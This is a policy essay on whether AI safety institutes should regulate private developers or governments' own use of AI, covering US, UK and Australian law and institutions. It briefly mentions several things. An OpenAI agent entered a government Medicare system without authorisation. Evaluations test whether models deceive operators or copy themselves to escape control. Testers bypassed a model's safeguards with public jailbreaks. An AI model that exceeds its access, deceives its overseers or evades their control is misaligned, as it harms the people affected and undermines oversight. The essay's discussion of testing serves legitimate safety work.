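# Should government AI safety bodies regulate the government's own use of AI, or private AI developers?

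## AI safety institutes and the two jobs they might be given

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and advises government on what it finds. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, France, South Korea, Singapore and Australia have since set up similar bodies. Most of them have no power to give orders. Whether they should have that power over the companies that make AI is a separate question from whether they should have it over the public agencies that use it.

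Suppose a welfare ministry buys a model from a company to flag benefit claims that look fraudulent. The model flags a few thousand honest people, their payments stop, and some wait months to get the money back. The company might be at fault because it trained the model on data that led it to treat irregular working hours as a sign of fraud, and never tested for this. Or the model might be adequate and the ministry at fault, because it set the threshold for suspicion too low, used old income records, or let a flag stop a payment before an official had opened the file. An institute with power over companies could have made the company test and fix the model before selling it. An institute with power over ministries could have forbidden this one to stop payments because of a flag alone. An institute could also have had both powers, or had neither and simply measured how often the model was wrong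 and told the minister.

The company in this story is the developer, which trains and releases AI models. The ministry is the deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources makes a similar distinction in *Keep Australians safe*, where "upstream" risks come from what a model can do and how its makers built and trained it, and "downstream" harms are what people suffer once somebody uses it. The benefits case could involve either or both, and it may take a technical investigation to find out which.

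Governments build AI as well as buy it, so they can be developers as well as users. Australia's government is developing its own AI tools to detect fraud, according to the same department. A ministry that builds its own model has no outside developer to blame, so "the government's own use" has to cover AI that public bodies buy, build or run for their own work, from benefits decisions to policing and defence. Banks and private hospitals also deploy AI, but they mostly have sector regulators already, and the argument over institutes is mainly about governments and private developers.

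### Where the institutes came from

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, when it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it made the group permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives ministers' reasons for creating the institute. The minister in charge, Michelle Donelan, compared ChatGPT to Sputnik, and the plan reads as if the government had been caught by surprise and did not want that to happen again. Only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced models. Most of the testing was done by the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some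 tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also thought they understood the technology too poorly to write good rules for it. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

The institute's founding bears directly on the benefits case because it separated the institute from the officials concerned with the state's own use of AI. The taskforce had three jobs: safety research, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and building up Britain's AI capabilities. Only the safety research went to the institute, while the other two jobs stayed with policy teams in the department. But none of the three jobs was to police the public sector's use of AI.

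The United States announced its institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) group these three together because all are technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy as a whole, and none has regulatory powers. They note that critics had already complained that such institutes might specialise too narrowly and neglect matters like fairness and bias. Unfairness and bias are quite likely to be the problem when a benefits model goes wrong.

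### Testing a model and regulating it

People often speak of the institutes as if they "oversee" AI, which runs together four activities that differ a good deal in force.

Evaluating a model means putting it through structured tests and recording what it does. The British plan of 2023 named four areas:

- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, make weapons or run a disinformation campaign;
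- what it might do to society, including biased outputs and discrimination;
- whether its safeguards hold up when a determined user tries to break them;
- whether it might slip out of human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that such a test is not pass/fail and sets no conditions for release. The institute does not certify any system as safe, and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to put a model on the market.

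Advising means passing the results to people who can act on them. In September 2026, Britain's AI minister reported one such result to Parliament (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) This finding is alarming and useful for a minister to have, but it doesn't oblige any company to do anything.

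Standard-setting means writing down how a job ought to be done. In the United States this falls to NIST, the federal standards agency, which houses the American institute. NIST has a draft out for comment until February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Companies may ignore such a document unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them to follow it. Araujo and colleagues found that institutes differ in how closely their standards are tied to regulation. The American and Japanese institutes develop light-touch procedures, while the standards that the European Union's AI Office works on feed into regulation.

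Regulating means setting binding rules, checking whether people comply, and imposing consequences when they don't. A body that only checks compliance has no power to act on the violations it finds.

In the benefits case, an evaluator might report that the model wrongly flags one honest claimant in twenty. An adviser would tell the minister that this error rate is too high. A standard-setter would publish a sound method for measuring the error, so that the next ministry does not have to invent its own. Only a regulator could keep the model off the market, or stop the ministry from using it, until the error rate fell.

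One body can do all of this. The EU AI Office regulates AI across the European market, and it also has a safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and partners with the institutes. Governments elsewhere chose to keep the functions separate. The founding paper for Britain's institute states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation".

### What three institutes may do today

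The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, awards research grants, and tests leading models before and after their release. It gets early access to those models by working with the companies, and claims no power to demand access. The OECD's policy entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) classifies it as an advisory body, which seems right.

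The institute's place in Whitehall may be changing. Its website still listed it under the same department at the end of November 2026, when it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. But the government had issued the AI minister's October speech, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), in the name of the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

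UK AISI says little about its own role in the public sector's use of AI. Its founders expected it to give other parts of government technical support in understanding AI, which is a more limited job than checking how they use it. Meanwhile, the government has become a keen user of AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and promises more such work. Under those plans, the institute evaluates new models and works with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) cause an incident.

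The American institute opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* in autumn 2026. The last change stems from an executive order that makes "super intelligence" the official term for AI. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with the order. NIST still writes "CAISI" in some notices.

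CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Its mandate makes it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems for back doors and hidden malicious behaviour. Another of its duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That doesn't rule CAISI out as a domestic regulator, but it would be an odd duty for one. So would supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy, which came first on the list of focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March.

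CAISI works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security on evaluation methods. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. Its mandate doesn't address how agencies use a system once they have it. In the benefits case, CAISI might well have tested the model, but the threshold, the stale records and the missing official would have been someone else's responsibility.

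Australia's institute is the youngest and by far the smallest of the three. Ministers announced it in November 2025 and placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts its budget at A$29.4 million over four years, compared with about A$460 million for the British institute in a single spending review. The Australian institute's stated goals are to analyse and test new models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to AI risks and harms, and shape safe AI development and international governance.

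The Australian institute is supposed to help existing regulators make sure that AI companies obey Australian law. This puts it closer to enforcement than its British and American counterparts, but the regulators keep the enforcement powers. Its role with government agencies is also limited to support. It promotes responsible use of AI across government and can tell an agency that a kind of system tends to fail, but its listed functions don't include the authority to make an agency stop using one.

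Even so, the two jobs are taking shape fastest in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without authorisation. In November, as White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that developers of frontier models would have to assess risks, report incidents and submit to third-party evaluation, overseen by a new AI safety regulator. Separately, the Attorney-General's Department lists a framework for regulating automated decisions by federal agencies among the government's AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General in the lead. Under these plans, one office would have dealt with the company in the benefits case and another with the ministry.

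The institutes lack some of the expertise, as well as the power, to oversee government use of AI. The British list of things to test in 2023 included bias and discrimination. The research areas that UK AISI now gives as examples include cyber misuse, safeguards, control, autonomy and human influence, but not bias. The risks CAISI names are narrower still. If these institutes took on benefits decisions now, they would bring skill at testing models but, judging by their published priorities, much less practice at assessing whether an office treats claimants fairly.

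### Who already governs the state's own use

An institute that took on the government's own use of AI would also find other offices there before it.

- In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI.
- In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency issues the Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government.
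- In Britain, the Government Digital Service publishes guidance on AI for departments and runs the standard under which they disclose the algorithmic tools they use.

According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Australia's new Office of AI, in the prime minister's department, will coordinate the design of national AI standards and bring together AI work from across government.

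Private developers had no such long-standing supervisor when the institutes opened, which is partly why people look to the institutes to fill that role. Views on what the institutes should do fall into four groups. The first is that an institute should test models and advise government but regulate no one. The second is that it should have binding powers over the companies that develop AI. The third is that the state should put its own use of AI under enforceable rules before it regulates anyone else's. The fourth is that government use should be overseen by a body outside the executive, one that does not answer to the ministers whose departments it checks.

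## The legal authority needed over agencies and over companies

A government can get the legal power to regulate its own agencies far more easily than the power to regulate private companies. A president can order the Department of Labor to stop using an AI model because the department is part of the executive branch, which the president runs. The order needs no new law unless a statute requires the department to use the model. To stop a company from selling the same model to the public, the president normally needs a statute in which Congress has given some official that power and set limits on it. The company can then argue in court that the official overstepped those limits.

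In an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump called for binding directives for agencies and a voluntary framework for companies (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 30 days to issue the directives, which would cover the defence of civilian agencies' computer systems. Under the framework, which he told officials to design, a developer could ask the government whether a new model's cyber capabilities made it a "covered frontier model", and could give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners received it. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

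The president probably couldn't have created a licensing scheme. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), it would have needed a new statute from Congress or an existing one, and the order invokes none. Without either, the courts would have stopped it at once.

### What it takes to bind a company

In a regulatory statute, Congress names the body in charge, the duties it may impose and usually the penalties. The regulator then normally has to publish a draft rule, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. A company that objects can ask a court to strike the rule down. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to a regulator's reading of an unclear statute. An institute that tried to stretch an old law to cover AI would therefore have a weaker legal case than before, and CAISI has no regulatory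 statute to rely on.

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic promptly switched both models off for everyone. The letter was an "is informed" notice, a private message telling one firm that it now needs an export licence. Commerce had often sent such notices to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

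So the executive can bind a company quickly if Congress has already passed a broad enough law. It is doubtful that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 was broad enough. The act lets the Commerce Department control exports, and the department's rules also treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user types a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute that answer. Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

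Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers (distillation). But engineers can also work back, with difficulty, from a program's machine-readable code to its source code, and the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable code as an export. Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the length of the standoff at 18 days.

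A borrowed power like this works, but it is a poor substitute for a statute written for AI. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and it waited until July for permission to release the model widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats these events as de facto licensing. The think tank is a fierce critic of this administration, but OpenAI publicly said that it had limited the launch at the government's request. Officials reportedly finished the "voluntary" framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

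Governments can also bind companies by contract. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's OMB, gave agencies until March 2026 to require compliance with its principles in their contracts for large language models. A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore these terms, and the instruction lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

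### Orders that come and go quickly

A president can cancel an internal order as quickly as he can issue one. OMB's list of its memoranda shows that it paused federal grants on January 27, 2025, and rescinded the pause on January 29. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted from October 2023 until January 20, 2025, when Trump returned to office and rescinded it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in Trump's June order resemble tasks in the Biden order.

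The June order nearly failed. In May the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on planes to Washington. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had called him that morning to object. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that stable AI policy will have to come from Congress, at least under this administration. A president can't repeal a statute alone, because repeal takes a vote of both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto.

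Still, a new administration doesn't always cancel all of its predecessor's rules, even when it can. When Trump's OMB replaced the Biden administration's rules for agencies in April 2025, it kept the process for granting waivers and began requiring agencies to disclose them publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. OMB also dropped some uses, such as AI in election infrastructure, from the list that gets extra scrutiny.

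### OMB memorandum M-25-21

The replacement was OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), the closest thing the United States has to a regulation of the government's own use of AI. As the title suggests, OMB also wrote it to get agencies to use more AI.

The OMB memorandum rests on statutes as well as on two of Trump's executive orders. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue such a memorandum, and a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, added duties such as a yearly inventory of how agencies use AI. A new president could therefore rewrite most of the contents but would have trouble lawfully going without a memorandum. Delaying one would be easier, since the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that OMB had still not issued the guidance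 three years after the 2020 law.

The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to government services, health or public safety. OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of use are high-impact. One is benefits, including deciding whether a person remains eligible and detecting fraud, so an American version of the welfare ministry's model would be on the list. To rebut the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition, and OMB can ask to see the explanation.

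Whether an AI use counts as high-impact depends largely on what "principal basis" means. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources office, advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring is on OMB's list. As Alder reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting an AI's work has supplied a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will obviously affect who gets hired. OMB had written that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

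Anex-Ries is right to worry, because the agency decides for itself how independent its reviews are. In the benefits case, the flag stopped a payment before anyone had opened the file, so the model was clearly a principal basis for the decision. If the ministry had told an official to look at each file first, it could have argued that the model was only an aid. That argument would be weak if the official was busy and agreed with nearly every flag, but the ministry itself would judge it.

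Once a use counts as high-impact, OMB requires seven minimum practices. The agency must:

- test the system before using it, if necessary by querying the vendor's service or sending the vendor test data, when it can't get at the code or the model;
- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it, and get an official to sign for the risk;
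- keep monitoring the system for harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people timely human review and a chance to appeal;
- let users and the public send feedback, and use it.

These practices would have helped with most of the problems in the benefits case. Testing could have shown that the model wrongly flagged irregular working hours as fraud, and the review of data quality should have caught the old income records. But several of the practices are qualified. The right to an appeal, for example, applies only "when appropriate".

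Agencies can legitimately depart from the practices in two ways. An agency can run a pilot without them if the pilot is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it, but it should still follow them where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

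Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the deadline at April 3, 2026. It also prohibits agencies from leaving anything out of their public inventories to hide a violation or avoid embarrassment. An agency that lawfully keeps a use of AI secret must still publish how many requirements it has waived.

A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the chief AI officer the much wider power to waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21 should still apply, but the directive doesn't require independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Tom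 Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that a ban with "its own off switch" hardly counts as a ban.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices. After that, an agency that does not follow them and has no waiver "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Each agency has to enforce this requirement on itself. OMB can demand reports and hold reviews, but it did not give itself the power to switch a system off, and there are no fines. Compliance therefore depends on how much pressure OMB and the president are willing to apply.

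M-25-21 has large exemptions. It doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices even for their other systems. The Defense Department does have to follow them outside its national security systems, but it doesn't have to list its individual uses of AI. OMB also excluded agencies' regulation of AI outside government and the development of testing methods for general use, and the latter exclusion covers much of CAISI's work.

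### Who can ignore an internal order

A president's authority over the executive branch doesn't extend to Congress, the courts or the states, which can use whatever AI they like. The states' independence matters a great deal for benefits, because states run unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Congress can attach conditions to the federal money that pays for these programmes, but OMB can't direct state welfare offices by memorandum.

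Independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission are a harder case, because Congress partly insulated them from White House control and lawyers have argued for decades about how far a president may direct them. M-25-21 still covers them, because Congress used a definition of "agency" that includes them. The same definition excludes GAO, the Federal Election Commission and government-owned laboratories run by contractors.

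People outside government usually can't enforce an internal order either. OMB wrote that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and Trump put a similar disclaimer in the June order. A claimant whose payments stopped because an agency had skipped its testing can't sue the agency for breaking M-25-21, and would have to find another law that it had broken.

### The laws that bind only the state

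The US Constitution limits what governments do but, with few exceptions, not what companies do. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that for disability benefits a full hearing after payments stop was enough. To decide such cases, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and the burden on the government of doing more to prevent one. The error rate of a model used to detect benefits fraud is direct evidence of that risk. If a government AI safety institute had measured it, a claimant's lawyer would want to see the results.

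She may also be able to ask a court to overturn the decision as arbitrary, under the Administrative Procedure Act or whatever appeals law covers her benefit. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's documents, whereas a company can keep its test results private unless a law or court order requires disclosure. But when the government buys its AI, agencies can withhold the supplier's trade secrets. The documents also have to exist. Under federal records law, whether an AI output counts as a record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it in making a decision, according to the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. A fraud flag that stopped a payment would seem to qualify, but agencies can destroy some short-lived or intermediate records quickly.

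All these protections work only one person at a time and only after the damage is done. Someone has to notice that a decision was wrong, find out that AI was involved, and then find the time and money to challenge it, which few people who have just lost their income can easily do.

### Two precedents from information security

Congress has already given technical bodies some power over agencies that they don't have over companies. Computer security is the obvious comparison because agencies and companies run much of the same software and face the same attackers.

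The older precedent involves NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, NIST develops security standards for federal computer systems, and the Secretary of Commerce can make them "compulsory and binding" on agencies. The president can disapprove or change them, and the scheme doesn't cover national security systems. A private bank can ignore the same standards unless a banking regulator or a contract requires otherwise. Similarly, NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary advice for companies that run critical infrastructure, but in 2017 Trump ordered every federal agency to use it.

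CISA has a more forceful power. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian agencies about security threats. CISA now issues them for the department. The directives must be consistent with OMB's policies and don't apply to national security systems. The department can also issue emergency directives. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately. It could only urge the thousands of companies that used Orion to do the same.

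An institute could get similar powers over agencies. The Commerce Secretary's existing authority over federal computer standards might already stretch to requirements for testing the security of AI systems. Using that authority to make a welfare office treat claimants fairly would be much harder, because Congress granted it to improve the efficiency and security of federal systems. The CISA model would suit an institute better. Under that model, a technical body that found a dangerous fault in an AI model could order every civilian agency to stop using it that day, while OMB made sure the order fit wider policy. A president could start something like this by telling agencies to follow the institute's instructions, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to make it last.

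But CISA can't fine an agency, and its director answers to the same president as the agencies it instructs.

### Britain's version

British ministers can also direct departments without a new law. The government made its standard for disclosing algorithmic tools mandatory for central departments as a matter of policy. Such a policy doesn't automatically bind local councils, police forces or the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Ministers need legislation to compel companies. The Data Protection Act 2018, for instance, lets the Information Commissioner demand information from public bodies and companies alike, order them to stop using personal data unlawfully, and fine them.

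The gap between policy and statute is narrower in Britain than in the United States for two reasons. First, a prime minister usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so a determined government can turn a policy into law within a year or so. Second, the Supreme Court held in *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015) that officials had to follow their department's published instructions unless they had a good reason not to. A British claimant may therefore be able to rely on an internal policy in court to some extent, whereas an American would face OMB's disclaimer.

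British public bodies also have extra duties. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires them to respect people's rights to privacy and a fair hearing, and the Equality Act 2010 requires them to consider how their decisions affect different groups. The Court of Appeal applied both laws in 2020, when Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The police had bought the software from a company that kept its training data confidential and had no Equality Act duty to check for bias on behalf of the people scanned. The court found that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, and that the company's secrecy did not excuse the police.

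Without new legislation, the prime minister could ask UK AISI to check departments' AI and tell departments to cooperate. UK AISI would need an Act of Parliament to enter a developer's laboratory without consent. The European Union chose to bind both public bodies and companies by statute, through its AI Act.

### The same model in an agency and in an app

Suppose an American federal agency uses the fraud model to check benefit claims. The company that made it also puts it in an app that landlords use to check prospective tenants' income records. In both uses, the model wrongly flags people with irregular working hours as fraudsters, so some claimants lose their benefits and some prospective tenants are turned down for a flat. The table gives the main powers under federal law and those of state attorneys general.

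| Who can... | The benefits agency | The company's app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| demand information? | Congress, GAO, OMB and the agency's inspector general; anyone through a freedom of information request, with exceptions; a court during a lawsuit | Congress by subpoena; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general during an investigation; a court during a lawsuit |
| order a halt? | The president or the head of the agency; CISA, for a security threat; a court | A court; the FTC, after legal proceedings or a settlement |
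| impose a penalty? | Normally nobody can fine the agency; Congress can cut its budget, and managers can discipline officials | A court, in a case brought by the FTC or a state attorney general, if the law in question provides for fines |
| sue? | The claimant, to get the decision overturned, usually after using the agency's own appeals; rarely for damages | The tenant, for damages under housing or consumer law; the FTC; a state attorney general |

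In a similar case, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement in December 2023 that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. Rite Aid had used it to spot shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged innocent customers. The FTC couldn't have done this to a federal agency. Tenants also won about $2.3 million in a 2024 settlement with SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants, after claiming in a lawsuit that its scores discriminated against them.

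Somebody harmed by the app therefore has a better chance of compensation than somebody harmed by the agency, and the company has more reason to fear a fine than the agency does. The person harmed by the agency has better access to documents and a constitutional right to fair treatment. The agency also has a boss who can choose to stop the model with a single instruction.

CAISI isn't in the table because it can't compel agencies or companies. A president could give it the power to demand test results from agencies and order a halt by memorandum, but the next president could revoke that power. Giving it power over companies would require an Act of Congress. So would creating a real penalty for agencies, and it is not obvious what that penalty should be, since a fine would only move public money between government accounts.

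## The view that an institute should test and advise but regulate no one

Some people think CAISI is better off without regulatory powers. They expect an institute to learn more, hire better people and help more of the government if nobody has a reason to fear it. Most governments with an institute have set it up this way.

Defenders of this arrangement mostly write about companies. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that a voluntary testing institution is the best way to give developers a financial reason to make their models secure. Republican senator Ted Budd told the White House in June 2026 that CAISI's experts had become a trusted resource for America's leading developers (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The first title of a Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act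 of 2026* (2026), covers "voluntary" standards and evaluation tools. Brookings and Budd don't discuss whether an institute should have power over ministries, but much of their reasoning applies to that question too.

### Why an institute might work better without powers

When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers need to find out whether it lacks the knowledge or its developer trained it to refuse. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A company has to trust the recipient a great deal to share these versions. If the recipient could also fine the company or keep the model off the market, the company's lawyers would presumably want to read every message first, and its engineers would answer only the questions they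 were asked. A statute that forces a company to hand over documents can't easily make its engineers volunteer their concerns. UK AISI says that its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support their decisions about safety.

Aviation has had a version of this arrangement since the 1970s. American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which can't take away their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can, encourages them to report by generally waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation. The example supports keeping the tester separate from the regulator, but it doesn't support having no regulator, because pilots would have less reason to report if there were no penalty to waive.

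It is hard to tell how much an institute's lack of regulatory powers helps it work with AI developers. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the think tank ICFG, reports that some developers told ICFG they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that competence matters at least as much as having no power to regulate.

The argument about recruitment is similar. People who can test a frontier model could usually earn far more at a company that builds one. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes the institute as a "start-up in government", which is presumably meant to appeal to them. CAISI is tiny, but it hired Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Many such researchers would probably rather run experiments than draft enforcement notices and defend them in court.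 A regulator would also need strict rules about hiring from the companies it regulates, which employ most of the people with the right experience.

But Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, gives other reasons why governments struggle to hire. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he mentions rigid promotion structures, slow security clearance and standard hiring methods that overlook people with rare skills. He thinks UK AISI attracted good people through its mission and special permission to hire faster. A regulator could also have an attractive mission and permission to hire faster.

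The best of the three arguments is probably that one team can serve everyone. Few people can do this work, and if the medicines regulator, the privacy commissioner and the welfare ministry each tried to hire a team, they would compete for the same candidates. According to its *About us* page, Australia's AI Safety Institute gives technical information to regulators and agencies and works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding. Wallich and a colleague at UK AISI developed training that has reached more than 400 civil servants.

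A team that serves everyone also depends on people continuing to ask for its help. Suppose an official in the welfare ministry starts to suspect that the fraud model is flagging honest people. She can ask an adviser to look into it and, if the adviser finds a problem, fix it quietly. If the institute could announce the violation and order the ministry to switch the model off, her minister might prefer that she didn't ask. The drawback of fixing the problem quietly is that the people who lost their payments may never find out why.

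### Voluntary testing of companies' models

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements in August 2024, gaining access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release. In November 2024 it published a test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber capabilities, software development and safeguards. Its researchers got past the safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", tricks for making a model answer forbidden questions. A month later it published a test of OpenAI's o1, 13 days after OpenAI released the full model, so testing a model before release doesn't guarantee that the public sees the results before release.

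In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", meaning that CAISI tells a company what it found and the company decides how to respond.

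An institute that only tests and advises can still influence a company by telling its customers what it finds. Brookings relied on this mechanism, since a public report that a model has weak safeguards would reduce the developer's sales. The mechanism stopped working properly in June 2026, when Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In his letter, Budd asked for publication to resume.

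CAISI still publishes some of its work, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, and CAISI has also published guidance. But an American hospital or government department can learn little from reports on Chinese models about the American models it is more likely to buy. The reports on Chinese models may also contain less than they used to. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)).

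Unless CAISI publishes its findings, its influence depends on whether officials listen, and they don't always. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department sent its export-control letter. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, concludes that these tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

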